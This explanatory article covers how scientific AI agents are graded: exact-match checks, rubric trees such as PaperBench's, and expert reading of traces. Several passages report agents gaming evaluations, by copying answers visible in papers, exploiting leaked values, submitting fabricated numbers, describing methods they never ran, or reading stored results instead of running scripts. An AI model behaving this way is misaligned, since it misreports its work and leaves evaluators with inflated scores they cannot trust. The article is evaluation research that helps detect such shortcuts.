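# Grading scientific AI agents by exact match, by rubric and by expert reading of traces

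## What a research agent produces and three ways to grade it

A scientific AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter and a file system, until it submits a result. Researchers use these agents to replicate published papers, analyse datasets and carry out follow-up studies, work that can take a human scientist minutes to weeks. Someone then has to judge the quality of the result.

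Evaluators grade a research agent's work in three main ways. In exact-match grading, a program compares a value from the agent with a reference answer that the evaluators accepted as correct in advance. In rubric grading, a person or a language model scores the work against a written list of criteria. In expert trace annotation, a scientist from the field reads the record of what the agent did and marks the errors and the sound steps. The methods differ in cost and in the faults they catch, and the same work can pass under one and lose marks under another.

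### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 astrophysics papers, split into 111 tasks with the help of the papers' authors. The agent starts with the text of the paper (minus the numbers it has to reproduce), the data and a set of instructions. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run Python code and shell commands and edit files. The model writes a message, usually containing code. The sandbox executes the code and returns the output or an error, which the model uses to choose its next step.

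The run ends when the agent calls a submit function or reaches a limit, in this case six hours or five million tokens (chunks of text, each about the size of a short word). Most agents stopped well before either limit, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not overcome. The median run took 2 minutes for the fastest model and 40 minutes for the slowest.

An agent's submission is the work it hands in. In ReplicationBench this is a set of labelled numbers with no explanation, and the agent has to enter "None" for anything it could not compute. Other evaluators require much more. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a summary of earlier work and an unresolved problem, but no method. The agents had to form a plan, search the literature, run the study, analyse the results, write a report and review their own draft. The whole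 process took 92.3 steps on average. Exact-match grading would not work for 70 of the 100 tasks, because the original paper ended in a qualitative finding rather than a quantity that a program could check.

The trace is the full record of a run: the model's messages, its code, its tool calls and their outputs. Some researchers call it a log, a trajectory or a transcript. It often contains things that the submission leaves out. In one trace that Ye and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to filter a large table of stars, but its filter removed all of them. It checked the column names, then the coordinates, then suspected a mistake in the units of distance and changed the calculation. The filter still did not work, and after several more attempts the agent fell back on a simpler method that was wrong. None of this would be visible in the submitted numbers. A written report can be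 just as uninformative, because an agent may describe a method it never ran, so Fei and colleagues compare each report with the code and logs behind it.

### One wrong count, graded three ways

A very small task is enough to show how the methods differ. Bennett and Bovy (2018), in *Vertical waves in the solar neighbourhood in Gaia DR2*, used data from the Gaia space telescope to study how stars near the Sun move up and down through the disc of the Milky Way. One ReplicationBench task, which should take a human expert a few minutes, is to rebuild their sample by counting the stars in a Gaia table that meet four conditions:

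1. The star's parallax is greater than zero. (Parallax is the star's apparent shift as the Earth goes round the Sun, and one divided by the parallax gives the distance.)
2. The parallax is more than five times its measurement error.
3. The table contains a radial velocity, the star's speed towards or away from the Sun.
4. The star's distance from the Sun, projected onto the plane of the Galaxy, is at most 250 parsecs, or about 815 light years.

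The expected answer is 864,268.

The fourth condition is the easiest to get wrong. It describes a cylinder that runs up and down through the disc, so a star far above the plane still counts if its distance from the Sun, measured along the plane, is small enough. In code, the test is (1/parallax) × cos(b) ≤ 0.25, where b is the star's angle above the plane and distances are in thousands of parsecs. Elsewhere in the paper, Bennett and Bovy use a sphere with the same radius as a test case. An agent that confuses the two and leaves out the cosine will count too few stars, because the sphere fits inside the cylinder and excludes many of its stars.

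With exact-match grading, the agent gets zero, the same score as a run that crashed in the first minute. The tolerance, meaning how far a value may lie from the reference answer and still count as correct, is zero for this task.

ReplicationBench has no rubric for this task, but a plausible one would have five equally weighted criteria, one for each of the four conditions and one for the final count. A judge with access to the code would mark the distance condition and the count as not met and the other three criteria as met, for a score of 60%. The score sheet would also show which line was faulty, because the rubric's writer thought to list that condition separately. If the agent had instead read only half the table, all four conditions could have passed, and the wrong count would have been the only sign of the error.

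An astronomer who read the trace could note that the agent used a sphere, that it probably took the idea from the test case, and that the rest of the selection was fine. The astronomer could also explain that the sphere is a serious error, because Bennett and Bovy went on to find a dip in the stars' average vertical velocity at about 500 parsecs above and below the plane. A sphere with a radius of 250 parsecs contains no stars at that height, so the agent could not have reproduced the finding from its sample.

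Right answers can be misleading too. The first condition is redundant, because a parallax more than five times a positive error is already greater than zero. An agent that skips this condition still gets 864,268 and passes the exact match, but a judge applying the rubric literally takes off a mark for the missing step. An agent that remembered the number from the published paper and never opened the table would also pass the exact match.

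### How often a grader is right

That last case is a false pass, in which the grader accepts flawed work. A false failure occurs when the grader rejects sound work, for example when an agent selects the stars properly but misses the exact count because rounding drops one at the edge of the cylinder.

Researchers summarize such mistakes in several ways. For example, careful human readers might judge 40 of 100 runs sound and 60 flawed, while a grader passes 45 runs, of which 36 are sound and 9 are flawed.

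| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | Flawed runs that the grader passed | 9 |
| False failures | Sound runs that the grader failed | 4 |
| Precision | Share of the passed runs that are sound | 36/45 = 0.80 |
| Recall | Share of the sound runs that the grader passed | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85 |
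| Macro-averaged F1 | Plain average of the F1 for "pass" and the F1 for "fail" | (0.85 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.73 |

The 0.87 in the last row is the raw agreement, since the grader was right about 87 of the 100 runs. The 0.51 is the agreement we would expect from a grader that passed 45% of runs at random.

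Macro F1 and kappa guard against a grader that passes every run. If 90 out of 100 runs are sound and the grader passes all 100, its F1 is 0.95 for "pass" but zero for "fail", so its macro F1 is only 0.47 and its kappa is zero.

Correcting for chance agreement can change which of two results looks better. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans written by language models, two human annotators gave the same answer to 88.4% of yes/no rubric questions, with a kappa of 0.768. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, the best LLM judge (a language model that decides whether work meets a criterion) matched human verdicts more often, 91.1% of the time, but its kappa was lower, at 0.746. These figures imply a chance agreement of 50% in the first case and about 65% in the second. Raters who mostly answer "yes" often agree by chance, and 65% is the rate expected if both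 the judge and the humans marked roughly 77% of the criteria as met.

These figures may not be comparable between papers. "Macro-averaged" can mean an average over something other than the two verdicts; *Idea2Plan* averages over papers. Precision and recall also mean something different when the grader's job is to find faults. Fei and colleagues tested an LLM judge that read each transcript in a single pass. It agreed with human experts on 84.6% of labels for specific kinds of failure, but its recall was only 63.5%, so it missed more than a third of the failures the experts had marked. Most kinds of failure are absent from most runs, so much of a judge's agreement with experts comes from correctly marking them absent.

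The counts of false passes and false failures show whether a grader tends to be too lenient or too strict, which F1 and kappa do not. All the LLM judges in *Idea2Plan* tended to be too lenient, with more false passes than false failures.

### Why the ReplicationBench team did without rubrics

The ReplicationBench team scored submissions by exact match, within a tolerance, and asked experts to read some of the traces. It wrote no rubrics for the individual tasks. Christine Ye, ReplicationBench's lead author, explained this choice in a blog post of 24 November 2025, *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*.

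Ye's team had fairly high trust in exact-match grading because they deliberately picked papers whose core result was an exact value. This is a reason to trust the method on those papers, but not on research that ends in an interpretation or a proposed mechanism.

At the other extreme, some procedures were so subtle that Ye thought it most informative for experts to read and annotate the traces directly. One expert found that an agent had misused a software library for modelling the starlight in a galaxy's spectrum, and had then fitted emission lines over a wavelength range that left some of them out. Few rubric writers would be likely to list that second mistake in advance. Ye, who has published in astrophysics, could catch obvious departures from the instructions by reading the agents' comments, but admits that plenty of errors "fly completely over my head".

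Ye places rubrics between these two extremes on a "cost-expressiveness frontier", where expressiveness means how much a grading method can convey about a piece of work, including faults that nobody listed in advance. More expressive methods on the frontier cost more, so this placement is not a criticism of rubrics. But the team already had a method at each end, and found it hard to justify the cost of annotation and LLM judges for something in the middle. ReplicationBench relied on volunteers, and Ye was interested in what a community with a lot of niche knowledge and little money could do for itself.

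Ye allows that someone using the benchmark to train a language model might want rubrics, because they would add more signal. A model in training learns from the scores of its runs, and it learns little from a long series of zeros. Ye's team, however, was mostly trying to be useful to scientists.

I would not put too much weight on any of this as a general rule, and neither does Ye, who says the ideas in the post rest only on qualitative observations.

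The judgement comes from one team in one field, using 2025 models and papers chosen to suit the method. Ye also concedes a point against the post's conclusion, that grading by end results made the benchmark hard "partly for the wrong reasons". Replicating a paper takes a long chain of steps, and an early error can spoil almost every later value. A rubric is a natural remedy because it can give partial credit for sound steps. Ye replies that such chains are realistic in long tasks, and that the easier tasks usually come early in the sequence.

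The methods were also less separate in practice than the argument suggests. Ye and colleagues gave their expert readers written scoring scales, and later used an LLM judge to label traces by type of failure. They avoided the work of writing a detailed rubric for every paper, which PaperBench, an earlier benchmark of machine-learning replications, required.

### What goes into cost and expressiveness

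Each grading method requires time and money for at least three things, which are preparing the task, grading each run and checking that the grader can be trusted. With exact-match grading, nearly all of the time and money goes into preparation. Someone has to find suitable papers, write the instructions, set the tolerances and remove the answers from the manuscripts. Removing the answers cost Ye and colleagues less than $5 per paper. After that, grading another run costs almost nothing. A rubric takes more work to prepare, and an LLM judge adds a fee for every run and needs testing against human graders. Expert reading needs little preparation, but a specialist has to spend time on each new trace.

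How the three methods rank by cost depends on the number of runs. In ReplicationBench, ten authors each read traces from three models on one of their own papers. For a job of that size, reading may well be cheaper than writing detailed rubrics for 20 papers. Fei and colleagues had 800 runs and considered it prohibitively expensive to annotate them all by hand, so they built an automated judge. The ranking also depends on who pays, because volunteers' hours don't appear in a budget, although they are limited.

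Expressiveness also has several parts. A grade can give partial credit or only a pass or fail. It can show where in the run a fault occurred, what caused it and whether it affects the scientific conclusion. It may or may not be able to capture faults that nobody foresaw. Fei and colleagues point out that a score based only on the final result shows that a run failed, but not why, where or how. A rubric can locate faults and give partial credit, but only for what its writers listed. The astronomer's note about the sphere also covered the cause and the consequences.

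A grading method can be expressive and still be unreliable. The two annotators in *Idea2Plan* disagreed on more than one in ten of the yes/no questions they both answered. With exact match, any two people who compare a submitted star count with the reference answer of 864,268 will reach the same verdict.

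## Checking a final value against a known answer

Exact-match grading requires no judgement after a run ends because people have already made the necessary judgements during preparation. A mistake in preparation produces wrong verdicts on every later run. ReplicationBench is a convenient example because Ye and colleagues describe each step of its preparation.

### Choosing papers and writing tasks

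Ye and colleagues put out a call for papers in several astrophysics communities and also approached authors directly. They kept 20 peer-reviewed papers that reported several numerical results, came with complete data and had an author who would work closely with the team. The main computations also had to finish within six hours on a four-core workstation with one graphics processor. If a few of a paper's results needed more computation than that, such as a large simulation, its authors supplied intermediate data as the starting point for the tasks.

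Authors wrote most of the tasks for their own papers. Each task has detailed instructions that refer to the manuscript, an expected output and a difficulty rating on a logarithmic scale from 1 (a few minutes for an expert who did not write the paper) to 9 (several weeks). The average rating is 4.1. In one of the four hardest tasks, the agent has to build the force calculation behind Abacus, a program that simulates gravity among very large numbers of particles, and compare its forces with those from a high-precision method. The agent submits only the median fractional error, so work that would take an expert weeks is graded by comparing one number with the expected value, 0.000011.

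The instructions have to be precise enough that any competent reader would arrive at the same number. Otherwise the grader will fail agents for a reasonable reading of a vague sentence. But instructions this precise also specify what to calculate, and deciding that is much of the difficulty of real research. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure whether an agent can design its own project.

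Writing tasks by hand is slow, so the team also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to draft tasks for ReplicationBench-Plus. This set has 58 tasks from 11 papers that used ShowYourWork, a framework that regenerates a paper's results when its manuscript is compiled. The model read each paper and proposed tasks, answers and tolerances, which experts then reviewed. The prompt contains good advice for human task writers too. It rules out answers of zero, because they are easy to guess, and values that a paper took from earlier literature. If a result has an uncertainty, the task must require that as well.

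### Setting the tolerance

Two correct programs often return slightly different numbers because of random sampling or different numerical methods. The tolerance allows for these differences, and in ReplicationBench the paper's author chose it. The star count in the last section has a tolerance of zero because counting rows in a fixed table involves no sampling. Fitting a model with random draws needs a tolerance above zero because the result can vary between runs.

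The choice of tolerance can change the score. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent reproduced published papers in computational physics, and its values could be compared with 571 numerical claims. It came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the claims and within 10% for 83.2%. Doubling the tolerance would therefore raise the pass rate by about 7 percentage points with no change in the agent's work.

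The same data show why one percentage tolerance will not suit every quantity. For lattice constants, which describe the spacing of atoms in a crystal, 62 of 63 values were within 5% and the median deviation was 0.25%. A 5% tolerance would hardly distinguish a careful calculation of a lattice constant from a sloppy one, though it might be strict for a quantity that is harder to compute. Percentage tolerances also become too strict near zero. If a study estimates an effect as 0.001 with an uncertainty of 0.05, a 5% tolerance requires far more precision than the study had.

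A paper's author is probably the best person to set its tolerances, but the choice is still a matter of opinion. ReplicationBench-Plus prompted the model to use its best judgement and to choose the smaller tolerance when in doubt. A smaller tolerance reduces false passes but increases false failures.

### Hiding the answers

An agent needs the paper to learn the method, but the paper also contains the answers, so Ye and colleagues removed the figures and masked the target numbers. They split each manuscript into chunks of about a paragraph and gave each chunk to a language model, together with the paper's abstract, the task descriptions and the expected values. The model had to copy the text exactly, except for replacing the target numbers with a mask. A language model then searched the masked manuscript for anything that still revealed an answer.

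The search missed some masking mistakes. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, Ye recalls finding a handful of them by reading traces with suspiciously high scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, the models most prone to exploiting such mistakes. A masking mistake can go unnoticed through many runs if the agents ignore the leaked answer.

### From the submission to a score

A ReplicationBench agent submits its labelled numbers as a JSON dictionary, a standard text format. If the agent does the science properly but uses the wrong labels, the grading program cannot find its results.

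In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it broke the rules for output files on three tasks. On one of them, it replaced required column names such as "col0_tpm" with labels such as "Col-0", and the grader treated the columns as missing. When the evaluators left those three tasks out of every model's average, Opus 5 rose to second place with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458.

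Whether these were false failures depends on the purpose of the score. Most other models followed the format, and a downstream program reading the files would fail just as the grader did. But the original ranking was misleading as a measure of biological skill. Otherwise, the automatic scores agreed fairly well with experts' ratings of how faithfully 25 outputs recovered the biological meaning of the published result. The rank correlation was 0.76, although all 25 outputs came from one model, GLM 5.2.

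The last step is to combine the verdicts. ReplicationBench gives credit for a task only if every value in it is correct. It then averages the task scores within each paper and averages the 20 paper scores to get the final score. Because every paper has the same weight, a task counts for less when its paper has more tasks. A task is worth 2.5 points out of 100 if its paper has two tasks, and half a point if its paper has ten.

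An average score can also hide how rarely an agent completes a whole task. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, therefore reports both a weighted average, in which the accuracy of the reproduced data counts for 60%, and the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement.

### Nine numbers at once, and five steps in a row

A ReplicationBench-Plus task illustrates the requirement that every value be correct. When two black holes merge, astronomers can infer their masses from the gravitational waves. The agent has to find three peaks in the merger rate as a function of the heavier black hole's mass. For each peak, it reports the median mass and the 5th and 95th percentiles, for a total of nine numbers. The reference medians are 9.9, 19.0 and 33.0 times the mass of the Sun.

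Suppose an agent gets each of the task's nine numbers right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes the task with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. To pass 95% of the time, it would need to get each number right 99.4% of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. All nine numbers come from the same reconstructed distribution, so a mistake in building it would probably make several of them wrong. If the errors always coincided, the agent would pass 95% of the time. The true pass rate is probably somewhere between that and the rate for independent errors.

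The rule also makes guessing harder. Earlier gravitational-wave studies had reported peaks near 10 and 35 solar masses, so a model might come close to two of the medians from memory, but it is much less likely to guess all the percentiles.

The same task shows how formatting can decide the grade. The reference answer lists each peak as median, upper bound, lower bound, but the published instructions mention the 5th percentile before the 95th. Ye and colleagues shortened some instructions for publication, so the full version may specify the order. If it does not, an agent could calculate all nine numbers correctly, put six of them in the wrong places and get zero.

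Errors also build up along the chains of dependent steps that Ye describes. Suppose a paper has five tasks, each of which uses the result of the one before, and an agent performs each step correctly 80% of the time when given the correct input. The last answer is right only if all five steps are, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The average score over the five tasks is 54%, compared with 80% if the agent always had the correct input.

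If each independent attempt has a 0.33 chance of reaching the right final answer, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³ = 0.70. This is one reason best-of-N scores, which count the best of several attempts, are so much higher than average scores on ReplicationBench. The best result shows what an agent can do, but a scientist with a new question has no reference answer to identify which run is right.

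An evaluator could keep an early mistake from affecting later tasks by giving the agent the correct intermediate value before each step. However, the agent would no longer have to show that it can complete a long analysis on its own, and each value might reveal something about later answers.

### What the agents scored

Ye and colleagues ran seven models from 2025 with a simple set of tools. The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns come from separate tests of cheating and guessing.

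| Model | Average score | Best of N | Tasks completed | Right without running code | Score with answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22 | 39 | 88 | 5.0 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 33 | 93 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19 | 36 | 89 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 28 | 87 | 1.8 | not tested |
| o3 | 16 | 31 | 76 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 33 | 69 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
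| o4-mini | 14 | 22 | 61 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

The average scores have a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points, so the order of the middle models means little. The gap between average score and the share of tasks completed is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 93% of the tasks but scored only 19% on average, so a full set of numbers from an agent is very little evidence that the numbers are right.

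These models are now well behind the frontier, so the table does not show what current models can do. The tasks are still in use. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a version for Harbor, a framework for running many agent benchmarks in the same way. This version keeps 90 expert-reviewed numerical tasks and checks answers against the same kind of tolerance. Exact match makes such reuse easy because a short program can grade the answers without a judge.

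More recent scores on other benchmarks vary widely with the choice of tasks. In the first release of a science benchmark from Terminal-Bench, which tested 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the mathematical sciences, at 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for second place in the engineering sciences with 14.8%. On CORE-Bench, an older and narrower test of reproducing papers, an agent had already reached 95% in December 2025.

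### Right answers without the work

To test how often a model could pass by recalling results from its training data, Ye and colleagues removed the code-running tools and had each model submit its best guess for every task, ten times per paper. The share of correct answers ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 8.3% for o3. The team concluded that leakage was not a concern, but warned that these rates are not a strict upper limit.

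The conclusion is easier to accept for some models than for others. GPT-5 scored 18% with its tools, ten times its rate without them. o3 scored 16% with tools and 8.3% without, so guessing alone would earn it about half of its normal score. Half of its passes were not necessarily guesses, since values that are easy to guess may also be easy to compute, but the verdicts alone don't show how many were. Experts had noticed fabricated answers in some early traces. After improving the prompts and the masking, the team saw no further evidence of guessing in the final runs.

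In a further test, Ye and colleagues gave five of the models the unmasked papers, with the answers visible and the usual instructions not to copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 27.7%, and its traces included cases of copying after several failed attempts at the task. They write that certain agents scored "15-20%+ higher" in this test, but the published table shows a rise only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of about 9 percentage points, or 46% of its original score.

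The other four models did worse with the answers visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 15% to 6.2%, a loss as large as Claude's gain. Seeing the answers should not make an agent less accurate, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps only by chance. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much copying adds. The traces are a stronger reason to mask the answers, because they show an agent copying them.

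Hiding the answers does not remove every shortcut either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that reproduced figures by reading a text file in the repository when they should have run the scripts.

### Sound work that the grader rejects

CORE-Bench, a benchmark based on papers from computer science, social science and medicine, is the best-documented case of false failures. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. This is easier than ReplicationBench's task because the agent doesn't have to write the analysis, but the grading is much the same.

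The designers did not ask authors for tolerances. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. The usual formula is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where x̄ is the mean of the n runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a constant that depends on n. For three runs t is 4.30, and the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the code returned 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918, for example, the grader would accept anything from 0.900 to 0.930.

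The interval allows a wide range of answers when results vary from run to run. But if all three runs return exactly 0.915, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent whose computer produces 0.91500001 then gets the question wrong. A minimum tolerance, such as half a unit in the last digit that matters, would prevent this.

The problem came to light when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sayash Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the automatic score was 78%. His team checked the disputed tasks by hand, marked the agent's answers to eight of them as correct and removed a ninth task that nobody could complete any more because the original dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to 95%. The exact scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard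 are 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the whole 17-point gap to overly strict intervals, but Kapoor's own account suggests that better intervals would have prevented only some of the false failures. Those failures came partly from tiny numerical differences in deterministic results, and partly from vague tasks, where the agent chose a valid interpretation that the designers had not thought of or used a slightly different but correct method.

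The agent's software affected the score even more than the grading errors did. The same model had scored 42% with the benchmark's standard set of tools. This is not a fault in the grader, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether a low score comes from a weak model, a poor set of tools or a strict tolerance.

According to Kapoor, hardly anyone noticed the flaws in CORE-Bench's grading when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20% and most failures were real. As agents improved and solved the tasks with sound answer keys, tasks with faulty keys made up a growing share of the remaining failures. Kapoor estimates that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark, and that the rest needed checking by hand.

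ReplicationBench's best published score, 22%, is close to where CORE-Bench's scores started. At least one of its 111 tasks very likely has a tolerance that is too tight or an instruction with two valid readings, and stronger agents will probably expose such flaws. Until then, nobody knows whether a perfect agent could score 100%.

Bugs in graders can also favour the agent. Kapoor mentions TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, which counted empty responses as successes. People tend to look for grader errors where a strong agent fails, so they are less likely to notice a false pass.

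### Comparing whole tables

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues compare every number in a paper's results tables with the agent's number and grade how far off the agent is. They tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that human teams had already reproduced. The papers contain 222 usable tables with 14,214 filled cells.

A language model reads the paper and writes a description of the methods that leaves out the results. A second call to a model copies each table into a structured form that serves as the answer key, and a program empties a copy of it to make a template. The agent gets the description, the blank templates and the original data, but not the paper, and writes one Python script per table to fill in the cells.

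The team introduced this separation because, in early versions, agents that had access to the results often copied them. The team now also scans each run for forbidden files and web addresses, and checks whether any submitted numbers appear in the code without a calculation behind them.

A program compares each cell with the original and gives it a letter grade. A deviation of up to 2% earns an A, up to 20% a B, up to 40% a C and up to 60% a D. A larger deviation or a wrong sign earns an E, and a missing value earns an F. The program averages the grades within each table and then within each paper. For regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one variable is associated with another, it also divides the deviation by the standard error in the original paper.

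In an example from Kohler and colleagues, the published coefficient is 0.0515 with a standard error of 0.0147, and the agent's is 0.0529 with a standard error of 0.0179. The agent's coefficient is 2.7% off and gets a B. The difference is about a tenth of the published standard error, far too small to matter for the conclusion. The agent's standard error is 22% too large and gets a C. An exact-match rule with a 2% tolerance would fail both numbers.

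The results depend heavily on the standard of correctness. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with the open-source toolset OpenCode, matched the sign of the published coefficient in 91% of cases. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, but only 43% were within 2% of the published value. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched the sign for 68% of coefficients. The 91% figure also excludes coefficients that the agent never produced, and it drops to about 74% if those count as failures.

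Kohler and colleagues added a step to look for the cause of each wrong cell. For each cell graded B or worse, an agent compares the original code with the code under test and describes the difference that produced the error. Another language model then traces the difference to its source. The data may be missing, the paper's description of the code may be poor, the summary of the methods may have lost a detail, or the agent being tested may have ignored the summary's instructions.

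Badly described methods were the largest source of differences. A paper on American politics, for example, did not explain how its data recorded party membership. One agent assumed that the code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly chose 200 and got a better grade. Exact-match scoring would count the first result as the agent's failure, although the agent could not have known the right code from the paper.

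However, the number of errors that the system traced to the papers also depended on the agent. Every agent worked from the same papers, but stronger agents had fewer of these errors because they were better at guessing what the authors had meant. The causes are also less certain than the comparison of the cells, because language models assign the causes instead of a fixed rule.

Cell-by-cell grading also marks some correct results as wrong. Most of the very large deviations the team inspected came from differences in units, such as a paper reporting dollars when the dataset used cents. The answer key can be wrong too. In a check of 24 tables from five papers, the model that extracted the numbers made occasional small errors in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages.

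Results can also vary between runs, which is another reason for caution. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. For more than 80% of tables, the grades differed by at most one letter. Yet about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a statistically significant difference. An average over many cells was fairly stable, but the verdict on a single cell could easily have been different in another run.

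### Formulas and short text

Some research tasks end in a formula or a name. Such a task can still have a single correct answer, but that answer may be written in many forms, and a program that compares characters would reject most of them. The grader has to check whether the submitted answer is equivalent to the known one.

A common way to check a formula is to subtract it from the reference answer and have computer algebra software try to simplify the difference to zero. If the reference answer is sin(2θ)/2 and the agent submits sin θ cos θ, the software can apply a standard identity and accept the answer. A failure to simplify does not prove the agent was wrong, because the software may not always find the right steps, and for a broad enough class of expressions no algorithm can decide in every case whether a difference is zero.

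Graders can also substitute random numbers into both formulas. With θ = 0.7, both of the expressions above give 0.4927. A single disagreement beyond rounding error shows that two formulas differ, and agreement at many points makes it very likely that they are the same. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree with probability at most d/N when each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers. For degree 10 and a million possible values, each test has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a wrong formula, provided the arithmetic is exact.

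Choosing test values still requires some knowledge of the subject. The expressions √(x²) and x are equal for every positive number but differ for every negative one, so the grader should treat them as equal if x is a mass but not if x is a velocity along a line, which can be negative. Formulas also need agreed symbols, since software cannot match one author's g to another author's GM/r² unless someone supplies the definition.

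Numbers with units are easier to check because the program converts the agent's answer and the known answer to the same unit before comparing them, so 0.25 kiloparsecs matches 250 parsecs. This would have prevented some of the social-science agents' failing grades, but only if the tables and datasets had stated their units in a machine-readable form.

For short text, the grader usually ignores differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing, then checks the answer against a list of accepted alternatives. The same galaxy may be called M31, NGC 224 or the Andromeda Galaxy, and if the list omits one of these names, the grader will mark correct answers that use it as wrong. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing the right name would wrongly pass "probably M33, but possibly M31".

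When a correct answer can be worded in too many ways to list, evaluators often ask a language model whether the submission means the same as the reference answer. This question is much narrower than whether the research is good, and there is still one known answer to compare with. But the verdict depends on how the model reads the text, so this grader needs testing like any other LLM judge.

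## Writing a rubric

When no single value can represent the quality of a study, evaluators can write a rubric that lists in advance what good work would contain. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows the effect of a rubric on grading written exams, a simpler case. Small language models that used a rubric gave almost the same scores as the most expensive models. Without a rubric, scores were higher and the models disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the exam's official answer. Open-ended research has no such answer, so experts have to decide what a good study needs and turn it into questions that a grader can answer.

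### The tree behind a PaperBench score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has some of the most detailed rubrics for research agents. It tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and a list of clarifications, but it may not use the authors' code and never sees the rubric. It submits its own code with a script that should regenerate the paper's results. The evaluators then run the script on a fresh machine to distinguish the results it produces from any the agent saved while working.

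Each rubric is a tree. The root is a broad statement, such as "the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions." The writers divide this into individual contributions, and keep dividing those until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and an LLM judge passes or fails each one. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

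There are three types of leaf:

| Type | What has to be true | Main evidence | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a step correctly | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script has actually run a step | Source code and the log of the script | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output shows a result from the paper | The log and output files, without the source code | 566 |

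In the rubric for a paper on predicting what a language model will forget, one execution leaf requires the script to have tested a version of the method in every setup and recorded the scores. A result-match leaf requires those scores to show that removing one component makes the method worse in every setup. That pattern spans many scores, so it would be awkward to check with a tolerance around a single value.

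The writers also give every requirement a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent and not how hard it is to meet. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent score = sum of (weight × child's score) / sum of weights

The judge marks only the leaves. A program computes the other scores in the tree, and the score at the root is the agent's final score.

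### One error in a small tree

The star count from the first section illustrates this. Suppose an evaluator writes a small tree for Bennett and Bovy's paper with two branches. The first covers the sample of stars and has weight 1. The second covers the dip in the stars' average vertical velocity and has weight 3, because it is the more important finding. An agent again leaves out the cosine and selects a sphere, but makes no other mistake.

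| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The code applies the four conditions (four equal leaves) | Code development | 2 | 0.75 |
| Sample | The script applies them to the whole table | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Sample | 864,268 stars remain | Result match | 1 | 0 |
| Velocity | The code averages vertical velocity at each height | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity | The script runs and saves the averages | Execution | 1 | 1 |
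| Velocity | The averages dip about 500 parsecs above and below the plane | Result match | 2 | 0 |

The sample branch scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.625. The velocity branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5. The final score is (1 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.53, or 53%. The agent passed six of the nine leaves, so it would have scored 67% on an unweighted checklist.

If the tree had only its two result-match leaves, the agent would score zero. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that such a rubric would be valid, because replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other leaves to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

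They also considered the opposite, a rubric with only code-development leaves. In principle, correct code guarantees correct results, but in practice nobody can be sure code is correct without running it. They did release a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. For one model, o1, scores on this version and the full benchmark had a correlation of just 0.48.

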